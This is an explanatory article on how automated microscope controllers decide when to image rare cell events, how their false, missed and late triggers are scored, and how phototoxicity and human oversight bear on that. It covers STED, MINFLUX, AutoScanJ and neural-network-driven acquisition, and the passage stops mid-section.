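# Reliability and validation of AI decisions in unattended biological experiments

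## What the machine decides, and how its decisions are scored

In an unattended biological experiment, software chooses some of the steps while the experiment runs, and nobody approves each choice before it takes effect. For example, a microscope can scan living cells overnight, pick out the few that are about to divide and film only those. An automated laboratory can mix a set of reactions, measure the products and use the results to choose the next set. The controller is the software that reads the measurements and chooses the instrument's next action. In a closed loop, each result determines the next action without waiting for a person.

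Biologists want such systems because the events they study are often rare and happen at inconvenient hours. An early example, the 2011 program Micropilot, scanned cultured mouse cells at low resolution and used a classifier to sort them by stage of division. Whenever the classifier found a cell in prophase, the first stage, a laser bleached the fluorescent label in half of the nucleus and the microscope recorded how the signal recovered. *The rise of data-driven microscopy powered by machine learning* (Morgado, Gómez-de-Mariscal and colleagues, 2024) reports that four unattended nights produced results that would have taken an expert a month.

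The same classifier also determined which cells nobody would examine closely, so any systematic errors it made would bias the data. Such a system is reliable if its choices are right often enough for its purpose, and validating it means finding out whether they are. Both require a way of counting wrong choices, and how serious a wrong choice is depends mostly on how light affects living cells.

### Light, damage and the case for waiting

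Most of these microscopes rely on fluorescence. Biologists attach a fluorescent dye or protein to the structure they want to see, shine light of one colour on it and collect the light it emits in another colour. The illumination harms the cell, an effect called phototoxicity. Excited dyes react with nearby oxygen to produce reactive oxygen species, which oxidise fats, proteins and DNA, and intense ultraviolet or blue light can damage DNA directly (Gómez-de-Mariscal, Del Rosario and colleagues, 2024, *Harnessing artificial intelligence to reduce phototoxicity in live imaging*). The light also makes dyes fade permanently, which is called photobleaching. Phototoxicity and photobleaching often occur together, but either can occur without the other, so a bright image does not prove that the cell is healthy.

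Phototoxicity sets in well before cells die. Del Rosario, Gómez-de-Mariscal and colleagues (2025), in *PhotoFiTT*, measured it by timing cell division. They used a drug to hold hamster ovary cells just before division, exposed them to a known dose of light and timed their divisions once the drug was gone. Without the light, about half the cells had divided within 50 minutes. After a dose of 6 joules per square centimetre, the share fell to around 40% for red light, 30% for blue and 10% for near-ultraviolet. Near-ultraviolet light delayed division even at a tenth of that dose. HeLa cells, a human line, showed no discernible change at the lower dose, so a setting that suits one cell type may not suit another. Heavier exposure kills cells. In a test by Stepp, Tortarolo and colleagues (2026), in *Smart hybrid microscopy for cell-friendly detection of rare events*, half the cells showed a hallmark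 of death after five minutes of ordinary fluorescence imaging.

When researchers study cell division, the microscope's light can change the division itself, and every other demand on the microscope makes this worse. Sharper images generally take more light, faster imaging takes more exposures per minute, and a wider field of view reduces either speed or detail. Microscopists call these trade-offs the "pyramid of frustration", and *Smart microscopy* (Rates, Passmore and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase as the starting point for its review of the field.

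A human cell spends about 60 minutes of its roughly 24-hour cycle dividing, according to *CelFDrive* (Brooks, Toral-Pérez and colleagues, 2026). If a microscope filmed one cell for a full day at the rate needed for division, about 96% of the light would reach the cell when it was not dividing. The alternative is surveillance imaging, in which the microscope takes gentle or low-resolution images until the event of interest, then switches to harsher, more detailed imaging. This requires a way to recognise the event as it begins.

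### Once round the loop

*Self‐Driving Microscopes* (Ward, Scheeder and colleagues, 2025) divides the controller's job into deciding what, when and how to image. The microscope that Stepp and colleagues built mainly automates the "when", and they describe its parts in enough detail for a reader to follow a single pass.

1. The camera takes a phase-contrast image, which uses ordinary transmitted light and needs no dye.
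2. The image goes to an analyser, which keeps a few recent frames and runs a neural network on them. The network's output is an event score, mapped across the image.
3. An interpreter compares the score with a threshold that the researchers fixed beforehand.
4. If the score exceeds the threshold, a scheduler changes the instructions to the microscope, and the fluorescence light comes on for at least a set number of frames.
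5. The microscope takes its next image under the new instructions, and that image goes to the analyser.

Step 4 is the trigger, the controller's decision that an event is present. Many working systems compute the score in step 2 with a plain rule, such as detecting a jump in brightness or a cell rounding up, rather than a neural network. According to Morgado and colleagues, the advantage of machine learning is that it can detect subtle features that such rules miss. But a person can read a rule and work out in advance what will set it off.

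Plenty of laboratory automation lacks this loop. A robot that photographs 96 wells every ten minutes follows a script, and the photographs don't change its route. Rates and colleagues use a strict definition that excludes even the autofocus systems of the 1980s, which measured and corrected the focus but left the acquisition settings alone. They also separate automation that tunes the settings only before the experiment from automation that keeps adjusting them during the run. The distinction matters for testing because a mistake in a script is visible to anyone who reads it and recurs in every run, while a controller's mistake depends on what was in the dish during that run.

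The term "closed loop" has two meanings. In control engineering, it means that the controller checks the effect of its own action and corrects for it. By that standard, Rates and colleagues class many event-driven experiments as open-loop, because the microscope carries out a preset response once the event occurs and never measures whether the response worked. The wider meaning, in which a result determines the next action with no person in between, includes these experiments.

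### Five goals, one of which changes the cell

Rates and colleagues classify smart microscopes by what the experimenter wants the feedback loop to do, and one system may fit several categories. Quality-driven systems keep the image good while the sample changes. Royer and colleagues' AutoPilot continually realigns the sheet of light that illuminates a living organism with the camera's focal plane. Event-driven systems respond to events in the sample. Mahecic and colleagues imaged mitochondria, the cell's energy-producing compartments, at long intervals and switched to short ones when a neural network detected a division. Target-driven systems keep a moving object in view. Rabut and Ellenberg tracked single cells in three dimensions this way and collected twenty times as much data as before.

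Information-driven systems use what is already known about a sample, or about the population in the dish, to decide where the next image will add something new. André and colleagues imaged many HeLa cells at low magnification, computed what was typical, and then had the microscope return to image cells of interest, such as those infected by bacteria, at high resolution.

In outcome-driven work, the controller goes further and acts on the cell to produce a chosen result. Passmore and colleagues used cells that migrate in response to blue light and steered them along a path drawn in advance. As the cell moved, the controller had to move the patch of light and the field of view with it, so each action altered the next image.

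A bad decision in event-driven imaging wastes light or loses a recording. In outcome-driven work, it puts the cell in a state the experimenter did not intend, and later decisions start from that state. The two kinds of work are less distinct than the five headings suggest, because event-driven systems can also alter the sample. Micropilot bleached half a nucleus at every trigger. NanoJ-Fluidics, another system that Morgado and colleagues describe, responds to a rounded-up cell by pumping in fixative, which preserves the sample for later imaging but kills it, so a mistaken trigger cannot be undone.

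### Wrong, missing, late or misplaced

A false trigger is one with no real event behind it, and it wastes light, time and disk space. In *Smart event-triggered MINFLUX microscopy to catch and follow rare events*, Alvelid, Koerfer and Eggeling (2026) used a microscope that follows single molecules to within nanometres. They traced many of their false triggers to bright spots that moved so far between frames that the software counted them as new. A missed event is a real event that produced no trigger.

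Two further errors are easy to overlook because the detector has found a real event. A late trigger catches the event after the part that mattered. CelFDrive, Brooks and colleagues' software for finding dividing cells and directing a high-resolution microscope to them, sometimes picked a cell so late in prophase that the protein movement they wanted to film had already begun. Most scoring schemes would count that as a success. A wrong-place trigger sends the detailed imaging to the wrong spot, usually because the surveillance and high-resolution views are not exactly aligned. Alvelid and colleagues occasionally have to correct a residual shift between the two coordinate systems, and their target regions are only about a micrometre across, so even a small shift matters. Brooks and colleagues realign their two objectives for every coverslip.

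Someone can count false triggers the next morning, because each one produces a detailed recording with no event in it. Missed events are harder to count because they leave at most a trace in the surveillance images, which no one has a reason to review. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a survey of machine-run experiments, points out that accuracy measured only on the data a system chose to acquire cannot validate how the system makes that choice. Measuring the miss rate requires recording a stretch of the experiment in full and labeling every event in it by hand.

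The misses may also share a pattern. A detector learns from examples that people picked, and Gómez-de-Mariscal and colleagues warn that event-driven imaging can favour whatever those examples contained. Unfamiliar versions of the event then go unrecorded, which creates acquisition bias, a difference between the recorded cells and the population they are meant to represent. *Visualizing the multidimensional landscape of biological variation in modern microscopy* (Müller, Göpel and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of bias among the main obstacles to sampling natural variation faithfully with microscopes.

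### Precision, recall and the weight between them

Precision and recall summarise the first pair of errors. Precision, $P$, is the share of triggers that were real events, and recall, $R$, is the share of real events that produced a trigger. Raising the threshold usually increases precision and lowers recall. A detector that fires only once, correctly, has perfect precision but misses nearly every event, so a quoted precision means little without the recall at the same threshold.

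Researchers who want to rank detectors need a single figure, and the usual choice is the F-beta score:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

The role of $\beta$ is easier to see with the formula upside down:

$$\frac{1}{F_\beta} = \frac{1}{1+\beta^2}\cdot\frac{1}{P} + \frac{\beta^2}{1+\beta^2}\cdot\frac{1}{R}$$

This is a weighted average of $1/P$ and $1/R$. The weights are equal when $\beta = 1$, and as $\beta$ falls below 1, the weight on recall shrinks with the square of $\beta$. Stepp and colleagues use $\beta = 0.1$, which puts 99% of the weight on precision.

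Suppose detector A has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.4, while detector B has a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.9. With $\beta = 1$, B scores higher, at 0.72 to A's 0.55. With $\beta = 0.1$, A scores higher, at 0.89 to B's 0.60. The ranking depends on the choice of $\beta$, which reflects a judgment about whether false positives or missed detections are worse.

Stepp and colleagues consider false triggers worse than missed events, which makes sense for their microscope. Its surveillance light is almost harmless, so after a missed event it can wait for another, whereas a false trigger exposes the cell to fluorescence for nothing. This argument is good as long as the missed events resemble the ones the microscope catches. If they differ, waiting longer only collects more events of the kind it already catches. An experimenter with one irreplaceable sample and an event that happens once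 would want $\beta$ above 1, to give missed events more weight.

A high F-score with a small $\beta$ can also overstate a detector's performance. Alvelid and colleagues report an F-score of 0.98 with $\beta = 0.25$ for one of their simpler tasks. Precision was 1.0 and recall was 0.73, so the detector missed about a quarter of the sites. With $\beta = 1$, the same detector would score 0.84.

### What rarity does to a good detector

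If 20 of 10,000 surveillance frames contain an event, a detector with a recall of 0.8 finds 16 of them. If it also raises a false alarm on 1% of the 9,980 empty frames, it produces about 100 false alarms. Only 16 of its roughly 116 triggers are then real, which is a precision of about 14%.

Nothing is wrong with the detector's eyesight, so to speak. There are just so many more chances to be wrong than to be right. The same recall and false-alarm rate give quite different results when events are more common:

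| Frames with an event, out of 10,000 | True triggers | False triggers | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | about 100 | 14% |
| 200 | 160 | 98 | 62% |
| 2,000 | 1,600 | 80 | 95% |

Precision measured on a test set in which half the images show the event is a poor guide to precision on a night when only one frame in 500 shows it. To reach 90% precision in the rarest case without losing recall, the detector could produce only about two false triggers in the whole run, a false-alarm rate near 0.02%.

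Plain accuracy, the share of all frames classified correctly, hides the problem. The detector in the example is 99% accurate, but a detector that never fired would be 99.8% accurate. Brooks and colleagues dropped overall accuracy because about 97% of the cells in a typical field of theirs are not dividing and would dominate the figure.

Whether 14% precision is bad depends on the alternative. If every trigger brings on 20 fluorescence frames and no two triggers overlap, the run uses 2,320 frames, of which only 320 follow a real event. Most of the frames are wasted, but the run still uses less than a quarter of the light that 10,000 fluorescence frames would have needed. The calculation also treats false alarms as scattered, when in practice they cluster. In work by Stepp and colleagues, folds in the cell membrane set off one early network for long stretches at a time. A hundred false frames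 in a row on one cell may be enough to ruin it, yet the precision is the same as if those frames were scattered.

### Who can stop it

A person can have one of three roles while a controller runs. In one of them, human approval, the machine proposes an action and waits for the person to approve it. Brooks and colleagues added a mode like this to CelFDrive after finding that imaging every detected cell missed too many of the moments they wanted to capture. In one run, the software proposed nine candidates, and the user imaged one of them after checking two more markers.

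With supervision and override, the machine acts on its own, but a person can intervene. The system of Alvelid and colleagues can run indefinitely without manual input, but a user at the screen can skip to the next site or delete sites from the queue. Other runs, such as Micropilot's four nights, have no supervision until morning. Even these are only partly autonomous, because a person chose the event and the examples used to teach the machine to recognize it. Ward and colleagues call event-driven microscopes semi-autonomous for this reason.

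Approval is probably the safest of these arrangements against false triggers, but it does not help with missed events, because the person sees only what the detector puts forward. It is also too slow for some events. Prophase lasts minutes, so a user has time to look at nine cells and think. An earlier microscope of Alvelid's, which Ward and colleagues describe, starts its detailed imaging 40 to 70 milliseconds after the trigger, too soon for anyone to approve it. For events that fast, people have to use their judgement beforehand, when they set the threshold, and afterwards, when they check the recordings.

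A framework in the journal *SLAS Technology*, reported by R&D World, proposes a firmer rule. It grades laboratory automation as assistance, partial automation or complete automation, and rejects "fully blind automation" as ethically unacceptable. Even the highest grade calls for a human checkpoint at every transition in the cycle of designing, building, testing and learning. That is a modest demand in synthetic biology, where a project may run for months or years, but applying it literally to a microscope that repeats its loop once a second would make the loop unworkable.

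Morgado and colleagues note that failures are hard to detect during long unsupervised runs. When nobody is in the room, the remaining safeguards are interlocks, which block certain actions whatever the controller requests, and decision logs, which record the controller's inputs, how it scored them and what it did.

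## Event-triggered STED and MINFLUX: fixed rules checked event by event

Hand-written detection rules are a good baseline for judging neural networks that do the same job. The rules stay fixed for the whole run, and when one triggers wrongly, a person can usually find out why.

Event-triggered STED and MINFLUX both use fixed rules. STED and MINFLUX show far finer detail than ordinary light microscopy, but only in a tiny area. In STED (stimulated emission depletion), a doughnut-shaped laser beam switches off the dye around a focused laser spot, so light comes only from the hole in the doughnut, a few tens of nanometres across. MINFLUX (minimal photon fluxes) locates one molecule at a time by moving the dark centre of a doughnut-shaped beam towards it until the molecule almost stops glowing.

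Both techniques scan the sample point by point, so the recording time depends heavily on the size of the region, as Carsten, Failla and Aepfelbacher (2024) note in *MINFLUX nanoscopy*. Alvelid, Damenti and colleagues (2022) report in *Event-triggered STED imaging* that their STED microscope took 218 seconds to record one frame of a region 80 micrometres square, but only 41 milliseconds for a single square micrometre. A calcium spike in a neuron fades within hundreds of milliseconds, so the microscope can film its effects only if something picks the right square micrometre almost at once.

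### From a calcium spike to a scan in 40 milliseconds

The 2022 system monitors neurons containing a dye that brightens when calcium rises, a sign that the cell is active. The aim was to see what then happens to synaptic vesicles, the small packages in which neurons store their signalling chemicals.

Each pass begins with a widefield image, a 20-millisecond camera exposure of the whole 80-micrometre square. The software smooths the image and compares every pixel with the same pixel in the previous frame to map relative changes in brightness. A pixel counts as a peak if its value on this map is the highest in its neighbourhood. The software discards peaks below a threshold as noise and sends the STED beam to the strongest one that remains. The analysis takes about 6 milliseconds.

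The camera and the STED beam have separate coordinate systems, slightly distorted relative to each other. The researchers imaged fluorescent beads with both and fitted a third-order polynomial that converts one set of coordinates into the other. The conversion had an average error of 54 nanometres, about half a camera pixel, and takes less than a millisecond. Switching the hardware takes another 11 milliseconds. The scan starts no more than 40 milliseconds after the event.

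According to the team's plain-language account, also titled *Event-triggered STED imaging* (2022), the user adjusts the rule before the run while watching which events it picks up, then presses a button that gives the software full control of the microscope.

### How the errors came to light

To test the rule, Alvelid and colleagues turned off the triggering and recorded eight cells continuously in widefield. They marked the calcium spikes by hand and ran the rule on the same recordings. On average, 91% of its detections were true spikes, and it found 76% of the spikes marked by hand. As a control, they extracted brightness traces from random positions in the same neurons, and these traces stayed flat.

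In more than half of the recordings every detection was true, so the errors came from a minority of cells. Most errors were caused by small, fast-moving structures resembling filopodia (thin protrusions from the cell surface). When a bright protrusion moves onto a pixel that was dark a moment earlier, the ratio between the frames jumps much as it would if calcium had risen. A rule that compares only two frames can easily mistake this movement for a calcium rise.

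The missed spikes were generally weak ones that stayed below the threshold. This is acquisition bias, and aiming at the strongest peak in each frame adds to it. Clusters of vesicles moved more in the triggered recordings than in those started by hand, with a mean squared displacement between frames of 0.046 square micrometres against 0.030. Because of the bias, this supports a link between calcium activity and vesicle movement mostly for strong spikes.

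In live use, the system triggered 186 times across 17 areas of cells, and again 91% of the triggers were true, which leaves about 17 false ones. The researchers could identify these because the software saves the widefield recording that led up to each trigger along with the STED images. It also saves a log file with the settings and timings of the detection and the scan. A reviewer can plot the calcium signal at the chosen spot up to the trigger and discard the recording if the signal did not spike.

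The STED images alone would not have been enough to check each trigger, because they show a different dye, attached to the vesicles, and vesicles near a passing protrusion may look much like vesicles near a calcium spike. Even the saved trace is weaker evidence than the uninterrupted test recordings, because widefield imaging stops at the trigger, so the trace ends before the signal fades.

The pause in monitoring during each recording also means that the 76% describes the rule's performance, not the whole microscope's. In one run of 4 minutes 24 seconds, the system triggered 12 times, and each trigger started a recording of 31 frames at 2.5 frames per second. The recordings total about two and a half minutes, so the system was not monitoring for new spikes for more than half of the run. If spikes were as common during the recordings as between them, the microscope caught about a third of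 all spikes in the run.

An event can also satisfy a trigger's rule without being the biological event of interest. Another rule on the same microscope triggered STED imaging when two vesicles approached each other and stayed too close for the widefield camera to separate, a possible sign of fusion. The STED images showed that many of these pairs were separate vesicles. Here the trigger selects candidates, and the STED image shows whether the vesicles have fused.

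### Three MINFLUX tasks and their scores

Event-triggered MINFLUX, published in May 2026, monitors the cell with confocal microscopy, which scans a focused laser spot across it. Alvelid and colleagues applied the method to three targets. Caveolae are small pits in the cell membrane, many of which stay in place for minutes. Dynamin is a protein that gathers around the neck of a vesicle as the vesicle pinches off from the membrane, which takes less than a minute. Gag is an HIV protein that builds up over about ten minutes where a new virus particle forms.

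Each target had its own hand-written rule. The table gives each rule's scores after tuning. The last column is the F-beta score, calculated with equal weight on precision and recall.

| Target | Precision | Recall | Reported F-beta score | Score with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caveolae | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.98 (β = 0.25) | 0.84 |
| Dynamin | 1.0 | 0.18 | 0.72 (β = 0.25) | 0.31 |
| Gag | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.67 (β = 3) | 0.53 |

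For caveolae, the missed sites matter little because most will still be there in the next image. The dynamin score reflects missed events far less, because β = 0.25 puts about 94% of the weight on precision. A detector that misses more than four in five events therefore still scores 0.72.

For Gag, the researchers chose β = 3, which puts 90% of the weight on recall. The two rules behave very differently despite their similar reported scores of 0.72 and 0.67. As tuned, the dynamin rule seldom triggers but is right when it does, while the Gag rule finds most events but more than half of its triggers are false.

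In the live experiments, precision was 65% for dynamin and 63% for Gag. The dynamin figure is far below the precision of 1.0 in the table, probably in part because the live runs used looser settings. Alvelid and colleagues note that users often favour recall when they tune a rule, and that the best settings depend on sample preparation and labelling. The 1.0 therefore shows what the rule can reach on those recordings, but it is not a reliable estimate for a new sample.

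### Replaying old recordings

The MINFLUX software has a simulation mode that needs no microscope and runs the detection rule on a series of confocal images from an earlier experiment as if they were arriving live. After marking the events in a recording once, a researcher can try any number of thresholds on it without exposing another cell to light. The STED software has a validation mode that runs the rule on live images but starts no scans.

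Replay lets researchers measure recall, because the recording continues whether or not the rule would have triggered. But if they pick the settings that score best on a set of recordings, the score on those recordings will tend to be too high, so a fair test needs recordings not used for tuning. The Gag recordings also held so few events that the scores varied substantially from one recording to the next. And a replay never pauses surveillance for a scan, so it doesn't account for the events that a live system misses while scanning.

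### Random sites as controls

If a microscope takes detailed images only where its rule detects an event, the biologist has nothing to compare them with. The MINFLUX software can also image random sites, chosen from a map that excludes areas where the labelled protein is bright. The biologist can use these control sites to test whether features in the detailed images are related to the event.

In the caveolae experiments, the researchers tracked two kinds of fat molecule, sphingomyelin and DPPE, at caveolae and at random control sites. They counted how many tracks passed through each site for every track that did not. The ratio was 0.16 for sphingomyelin and 0.09 for DPPE at caveolae, and 0.14 and 0.07 at random sites. Most of the difference between the two molecules therefore came from the way they move anywhere in the membrane. Without the controls, the results would have suggested that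 caveolae attract sphingomyelin.

A second measurement was better supported. Sphingomyelin moved more slowly inside caveolae than outside, with an inside-to-outside ratio of 0.92, while the ratio at random sites was 1.01, close to the expected 1. But the researchers tested each group against 1, not against each other. Because there were fewer random sites than caveolae, the control average is uncertain by about 0.07, nearly as much as the 0.09 difference between the groups.

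Only 26% of the true dynamin events showed a budding vesicle at the dynamin signal. In the rest, the fluorescent probe may have failed to enter the vesicle, the trigger may have come after the vesicle pinched off, or there may never have been a vesicle. A rate that low could mean the microscope was finding vesicles by chance, so the controls measured how often they appeared at sites without dynamin. A vesicle of any kind appeared somewhere in the scanned region at 9.5% of 42 such sites, compared with 39% of sites with dynamin. The rule clearly selected better sites than chance would, but most true triggers still showed no visible vesicle.

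The Gag controls support the same conclusion. None of the 41 sites without Gag showed a consistent outward bulge in the membrane, while 24% of the true Gag events did. Only three events showed a bulge growing over time, which is what the researchers most wanted to film.

These yields are low, but they are higher than a person's. The researchers also ran the dynamin experiment manually, watching the confocal images and starting each MINFLUX recording themselves. They took 109 seconds on average to find the next event, compared with 50 for the software, and captured a vesicle in 9% of events, compared with 26%. Together, these differences mean the software collects useful data about six times as fast. For Gag, manual monitoring found only one site, which never bulged. A controller can therefore be the better choice even when a third of its triggers are false, provided someone removes the false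 ones before the analysis.

### Sites that move, and a person's veto

A site can also drift during the scan. A caveola recording lasts about a minute and covers a region 1 or 2 micrometres wide, so a caveola that moves a few hundred nanometres ends up in the wrong part of the data. The microscope therefore takes a second confocal image after the MINFLUX recording, and the researchers refit the caveola's position and exclude sites that have moved. Precision and recall would not reveal this error, since the detection itself was correct.

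The user's option to skip or delete a queued site is more useful for Gag than for dynamin. A virus particle takes around 25 minutes to form and leave the cell, so the user has time to look. With dynamin, 54% of the budding vesicles that the microscope filmed were visible only in the first recording cycle of 20 to 30 seconds, so even a short delay while the user decides could lose one.

### Fourteen divisions in sixteen hours

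Sometimes a rule makes no visible mistakes. AutoScanJ is a set of scripts for the widely used image-analysis program ImageJ. The scripts let a motorised microscope find targets at low resolution and film them at high resolution. In *AutoScanJ*, Tosi, Lladó and colleagues (2021) ran the scripts unattended for 16 hours on a dish of LLC-PK cells, a pig kidney line. The system caught 14 cell divisions and recorded no incorrect events.

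The rule relies on a change at the start of division, when the nuclear membrane breaks down and tubulin, until then kept outside the nucleus, floods in. The cells carried a fluorescent label on tubulin, so the nucleus brightens when this happens. The software subtracts an earlier frame from a later one and keeps any newly bright patch with the size and shape of a nucleus. It accepts the patch only if the earlier frame shows a nucleus in the same place. This condition gives some protection against the kind of error that filopodia caused in the STED experiments, because a bright object drifting across empty background would fail it.

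Fourteen correct triggers in a row are good evidence that the detector's precision was above roughly 80%, but they are not enough to distinguish a nearly perfect detector from one that is wrong one time in ten. If the triggers are independent and each has probability $p$ of being correct, the chance of 14 correct ones is $p^{14}$. That is about 23% for a precision of 90% and 5% for a precision of about 81%.

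The run shows even less about missed events. Each trigger started an hour-long recording, during which the microscope did not look for other divisions. Tosi and colleagues describe the system as "blind" during these recordings, which took up about 90% of the run. The rule could make a mistake only in the remaining time, which was less than two hours, and any cell that began dividing during a recording went unfilmed. This is acceptable for a biologist who wants a set of good films, but one studying how often cells divide, or whether some divide abnormally, could not use the 14 films as a representative sample without further checks.

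The same software did worse on fruit fly neuroblasts, cells that give rise to neurons and move a great deal in the dish. The researchers wrote a different rule for these cells and took particular care to limit false triggers, yet about 25% of the detections were still false. A detector with that error rate would have about a 2% chance of getting 14 in a row right, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two experiments. Rates and colleagues call detection algorithms highly experiment-dependent, and here the clean record on kidney cells did not predict the result on neuroblasts. Tosi and colleagues suggested that a properly trained neural network could probably reduce the false triggers greatly.

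## Hybrid event-driven acquisition: a neural network that switches on harmful light

It is hard to write a rule by hand that predicts when a mitochondrion will divide. Before a mitochondrion splits, it narrows at one point, and a protein called DRP1 gathers there and squeezes. But some constrictions relax, and DRP1 also collects at sites that never divide, so a rule based on either sign would often trigger when no division follows. People also find divisions hard to predict. According to *Intelligent microscopy*, an account by the team that automated the task, a division is easiest to spot after it has happened, when it is too late to film the start.

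That team, Mahecic and colleagues at the Swiss technical university EPFL, used a neural network for this in 2022 and called the method event-driven acquisition. Their microscope took a fluorescence image every five seconds, and the network scored each location for signs of a coming division, based on the shape of the mitochondria and the amount of DRP1. When the highest score passed a threshold, the microscope sped up to 3.8 images per second. It slowed when the score fell below a second threshold. Freeman (2022), in *Intelligent microscope uses AI to capture rare biological events*, reports about nine triggers per run, each followed by roughly ten seconds of fast imaging.

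At those rates, a ten-minute run takes about 440 images, compared with 2,280 for constant fast imaging and 120 for constant slow imaging. Balasubramanian, Hobson and colleagues (2023), in *Imagining the future of optical microscopy*, say the system captured five times as many events as fixed-rate imaging. But if every image uses the same exposure, the cells receive nearly four times as much light as under constant slow imaging, and EPFL's *Intelligent microscopes for detecting rare biological events* acknowledges that the cells were more stressed.

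The 2022 microscope used fluorescence even while monitoring for events. In January 2026, Stepp and colleagues at the same university published its successor, hybrid event-driven acquisition, which monitors in phase contrast and turns on fluorescence only after a trigger. They used it to film mitochondrial divisions and contacts between mitochondria and small round organelles. Monitoring now harms the cell very little, so nearly all the harm comes from the fluorescence that triggers turn on.

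### What a trigger costs the cell

To measure the harm, Stepp and colleagues stained the mitochondria of COS-7 cells, a monkey kidney line, and took one image per second with a 100-millisecond exposure. They added a dye that enters the nucleus only when the membrane around it fails, a hallmark of cell death. After five minutes of fluorescence imaging, half the cells showed this sign. Cells imaged for an hour by phase contrast were indistinguishable from cells kept in the dark. The phase-contrast lamp ran at full power, but a filter blocked wavelengths below about 553 nanometres, which include the more harmful blue and near-ultraviolet light.

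The "dark" cells received some light too, because the microscope recorded all channels, including fluorescence, every 250 seconds under every condition to check whether the cells were alive. The test therefore shows that phase contrast added no measurable deaths beyond any caused by these checks.

The COS-7 test does not rule out milder harm. Del Rosario and colleagues stained hamster cells with the same mitochondrial dye, MitoTracker Green, and found that 0.6 joules per square centimetre of blue light delayed cell division by about 15 minutes. The fluorescence settings in the COS-7 test work out to 0.08 or 0.35 joules per square centimetre per image, depending on the laser power. Stepp and colleagues allow 20 fluorescence images per event, for a total of 1.6 or 7 joules per square centimetre. The comparison is rough because the cells differ and a drug had held the hamster cells just before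 division, when they are more sensitive to at least near-ultraviolet light. Still, a single trigger probably delivers enough light to change how a cell behaves.

A typical cell has one mitochondrial division every 3.2 minutes, so continuous imaging at one frame per second takes 192 fluorescence images per division. Stepp and colleagues estimate that their hybrid system reduces this number about tenfold, which assumes that every trigger is real. If half the triggers are false and each false one lasts as long as a real one, each filmed division takes 40 images, and the reduction is about fivefold.

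### How the light changes what the microscope records

Light can change the shape of stained mitochondria within seconds. In *The Curse of the Red Pearl*, Hemel, Knoops and colleagues (2025) stained human skin fibroblasts with red mitochondrial dyes and saw the mitochondria turn into strings of beads, with alternating narrow and wide sections. On a widefield microscope, the beads appeared about 20 seconds after the light came on, and the mitochondria returned to normal after it went off. This happened only when the researchers had suppressed mitochondrial division in the fibroblasts or severely starved them. Other cell types did not form beads. *Label‐free imaging of intracellular structures in living mammalian cells* reports a more general effect, in which repeated fluorescence imaging gradually breaks up the mitochondrial network.

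So a false trigger wastes light and may also make the illuminated cell constrict or divide later. The microscope may then film that event in response to its next trigger. Anyone checking the recordings would count the next trigger as correct because the event is real, but it would be a poor example of how an undisturbed cell behaves.

The network keeps scoring phase-contrast images after the fluorescence comes on, so if the light produces constrictions like the ones the network detects, the score could stay high and keep the fluorescence on. This is a conjecture, and the absence of beads in other cell types suggests that it isn't a common problem. Researchers could test it by comparing the rate of divisions in phase contrast before and after a cell's first trigger.

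The problem is more concrete for measurements of membrane potential, the voltage across a mitochondrion's inner membrane. Stepp and colleagues used a dye called TMRE, whose brightness follows this voltage, and saw significant fluctuations in 4 of 20 divisions. But light on TMRE can cause such fluctuations. *Individual cristae within the same mitochondrion display different membrane potentials* reports inducing them deliberately with continuous laser light on TMRE. One mitochondrion lost its potential after about 9 seconds and regained it at about 16 seconds. *Photo-Induction and Automated Quantification of Reversible Mitochondrial Permeability Transition Pore Opening* describes a likely mechanism for TMRM, a similar dye, in which illumination generates a reactive form of oxygen that makes a pore in the mitochondrial membrane more likely to open.

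Short exposures once a second deliver less light than a continuous laser, so the imaging may not have caused the four fluctuations. For contacts with lipid droplets (small stores of fat), neighbouring mitochondria in the same images served as a control because they had received the same light. Mitochondria touching a droplet fluctuated no differently from these neighbours. For divisions, a similar control would be to turn on the fluorescence at random moments and count the fluctuations that follow.

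Stepp and colleagues also removed the worst damage by excluding cells with visible signs of stress, such as fragmented or immobile mitochondria. Subtler changes are harder to screen out when the event is new to science because, as *Assessing Phototoxicity in a Mammalian Cell Line* points out, nobody knows what the undisturbed process looks like.

### Membrane folds and three changes to the network

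Only the labelled structures glow in a fluorescence image, but phase contrast shows most of what is in the cell, so the network has to find mitochondria among many other things as well as recognise a division. The early division networks failed at this and produced long runs of false triggers on folds and ruffles in the cell membrane. A fold that kept the score above the threshold for five minutes would trigger 300 fluorescence images, the number that compromised half the nuclei in the phototoxicity test. Stepp and colleagues judged these networks unfit to control the microscope.

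The 2022 network had already shown that such a detector depends heavily on shape. It recognised the last stage of division in bacteria without further training, probably because, as Freeman notes, the constrictions look similar and a protein like DRP1 marks them. This helped in the bacteria experiments, but the same tendency to respond to a familiar shape in an unfamiliar object may explain the folds.

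One remedy was to give the network several consecutive images instead of one. A fold and a constriction may look alike in a still image but move differently. For organelle contacts, using three images and changing the training together nearly doubled the recall of the best networks.

That change in training concerned the penalty that the network learns to reduce. The usual penalty, cross-entropy, adds up $-\ln p$ over all pixels, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct answer. Nearly every pixel is background, and thousands of tiny penalties can outweigh a few large ones. Focal loss reduces the contribution of pixels that the network already gets right. In its standard form, each pixel contributes

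$$-(1-p)^{\gamma}\,\ln p$$

Suppose 10,000 background pixels have $p = 0.99$ and ten event pixels have $p = 0.3$. Under cross-entropy, the background contributes about 100 to the total loss and the event 12, so training mostly improves predictions for the background. With $\gamma = 2$, the background contributes 0.01 and the event 5.9. Stepp and colleagues used a "soft" version of this loss, presumably because their labels are blurred spots with values between 0 and 1.

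For divisions, folds still triggered networks that had both remedies, so the researchers added a memory layer. Their networks are U-Nets, which compress an image into a coarse summary and then expand it into a map of scores. Without the memory layer, the network receives the five images stacked together, like the colour channels of a photograph. With it, the network compresses each image separately, and the layer, called a long short-term memory, combines the summaries in order. This consistently improved performance, and the resulting networks were good enough to run live.

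The last safeguard was the threshold, which Stepp and colleagues set where their precision-weighted F-beta score (β = 0.1) was highest. On a small set of test events, this can favour a threshold at which the network rarely triggers. With 18 real events, a threshold at which the network detects only four and raises no false alarms scores 0.97, while a lower threshold at which it detects 17 and raises two false alarms scores 0.90. Four correct triggers are also much weaker evidence of high precision than AutoScanJ's 14 in a row.

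### How an error can pass from one set of labels to the next

Constrictions are hard to label in phase contrast, so Stepp and colleagues built their training labels for divisions in stages, starting from the 2022 project.

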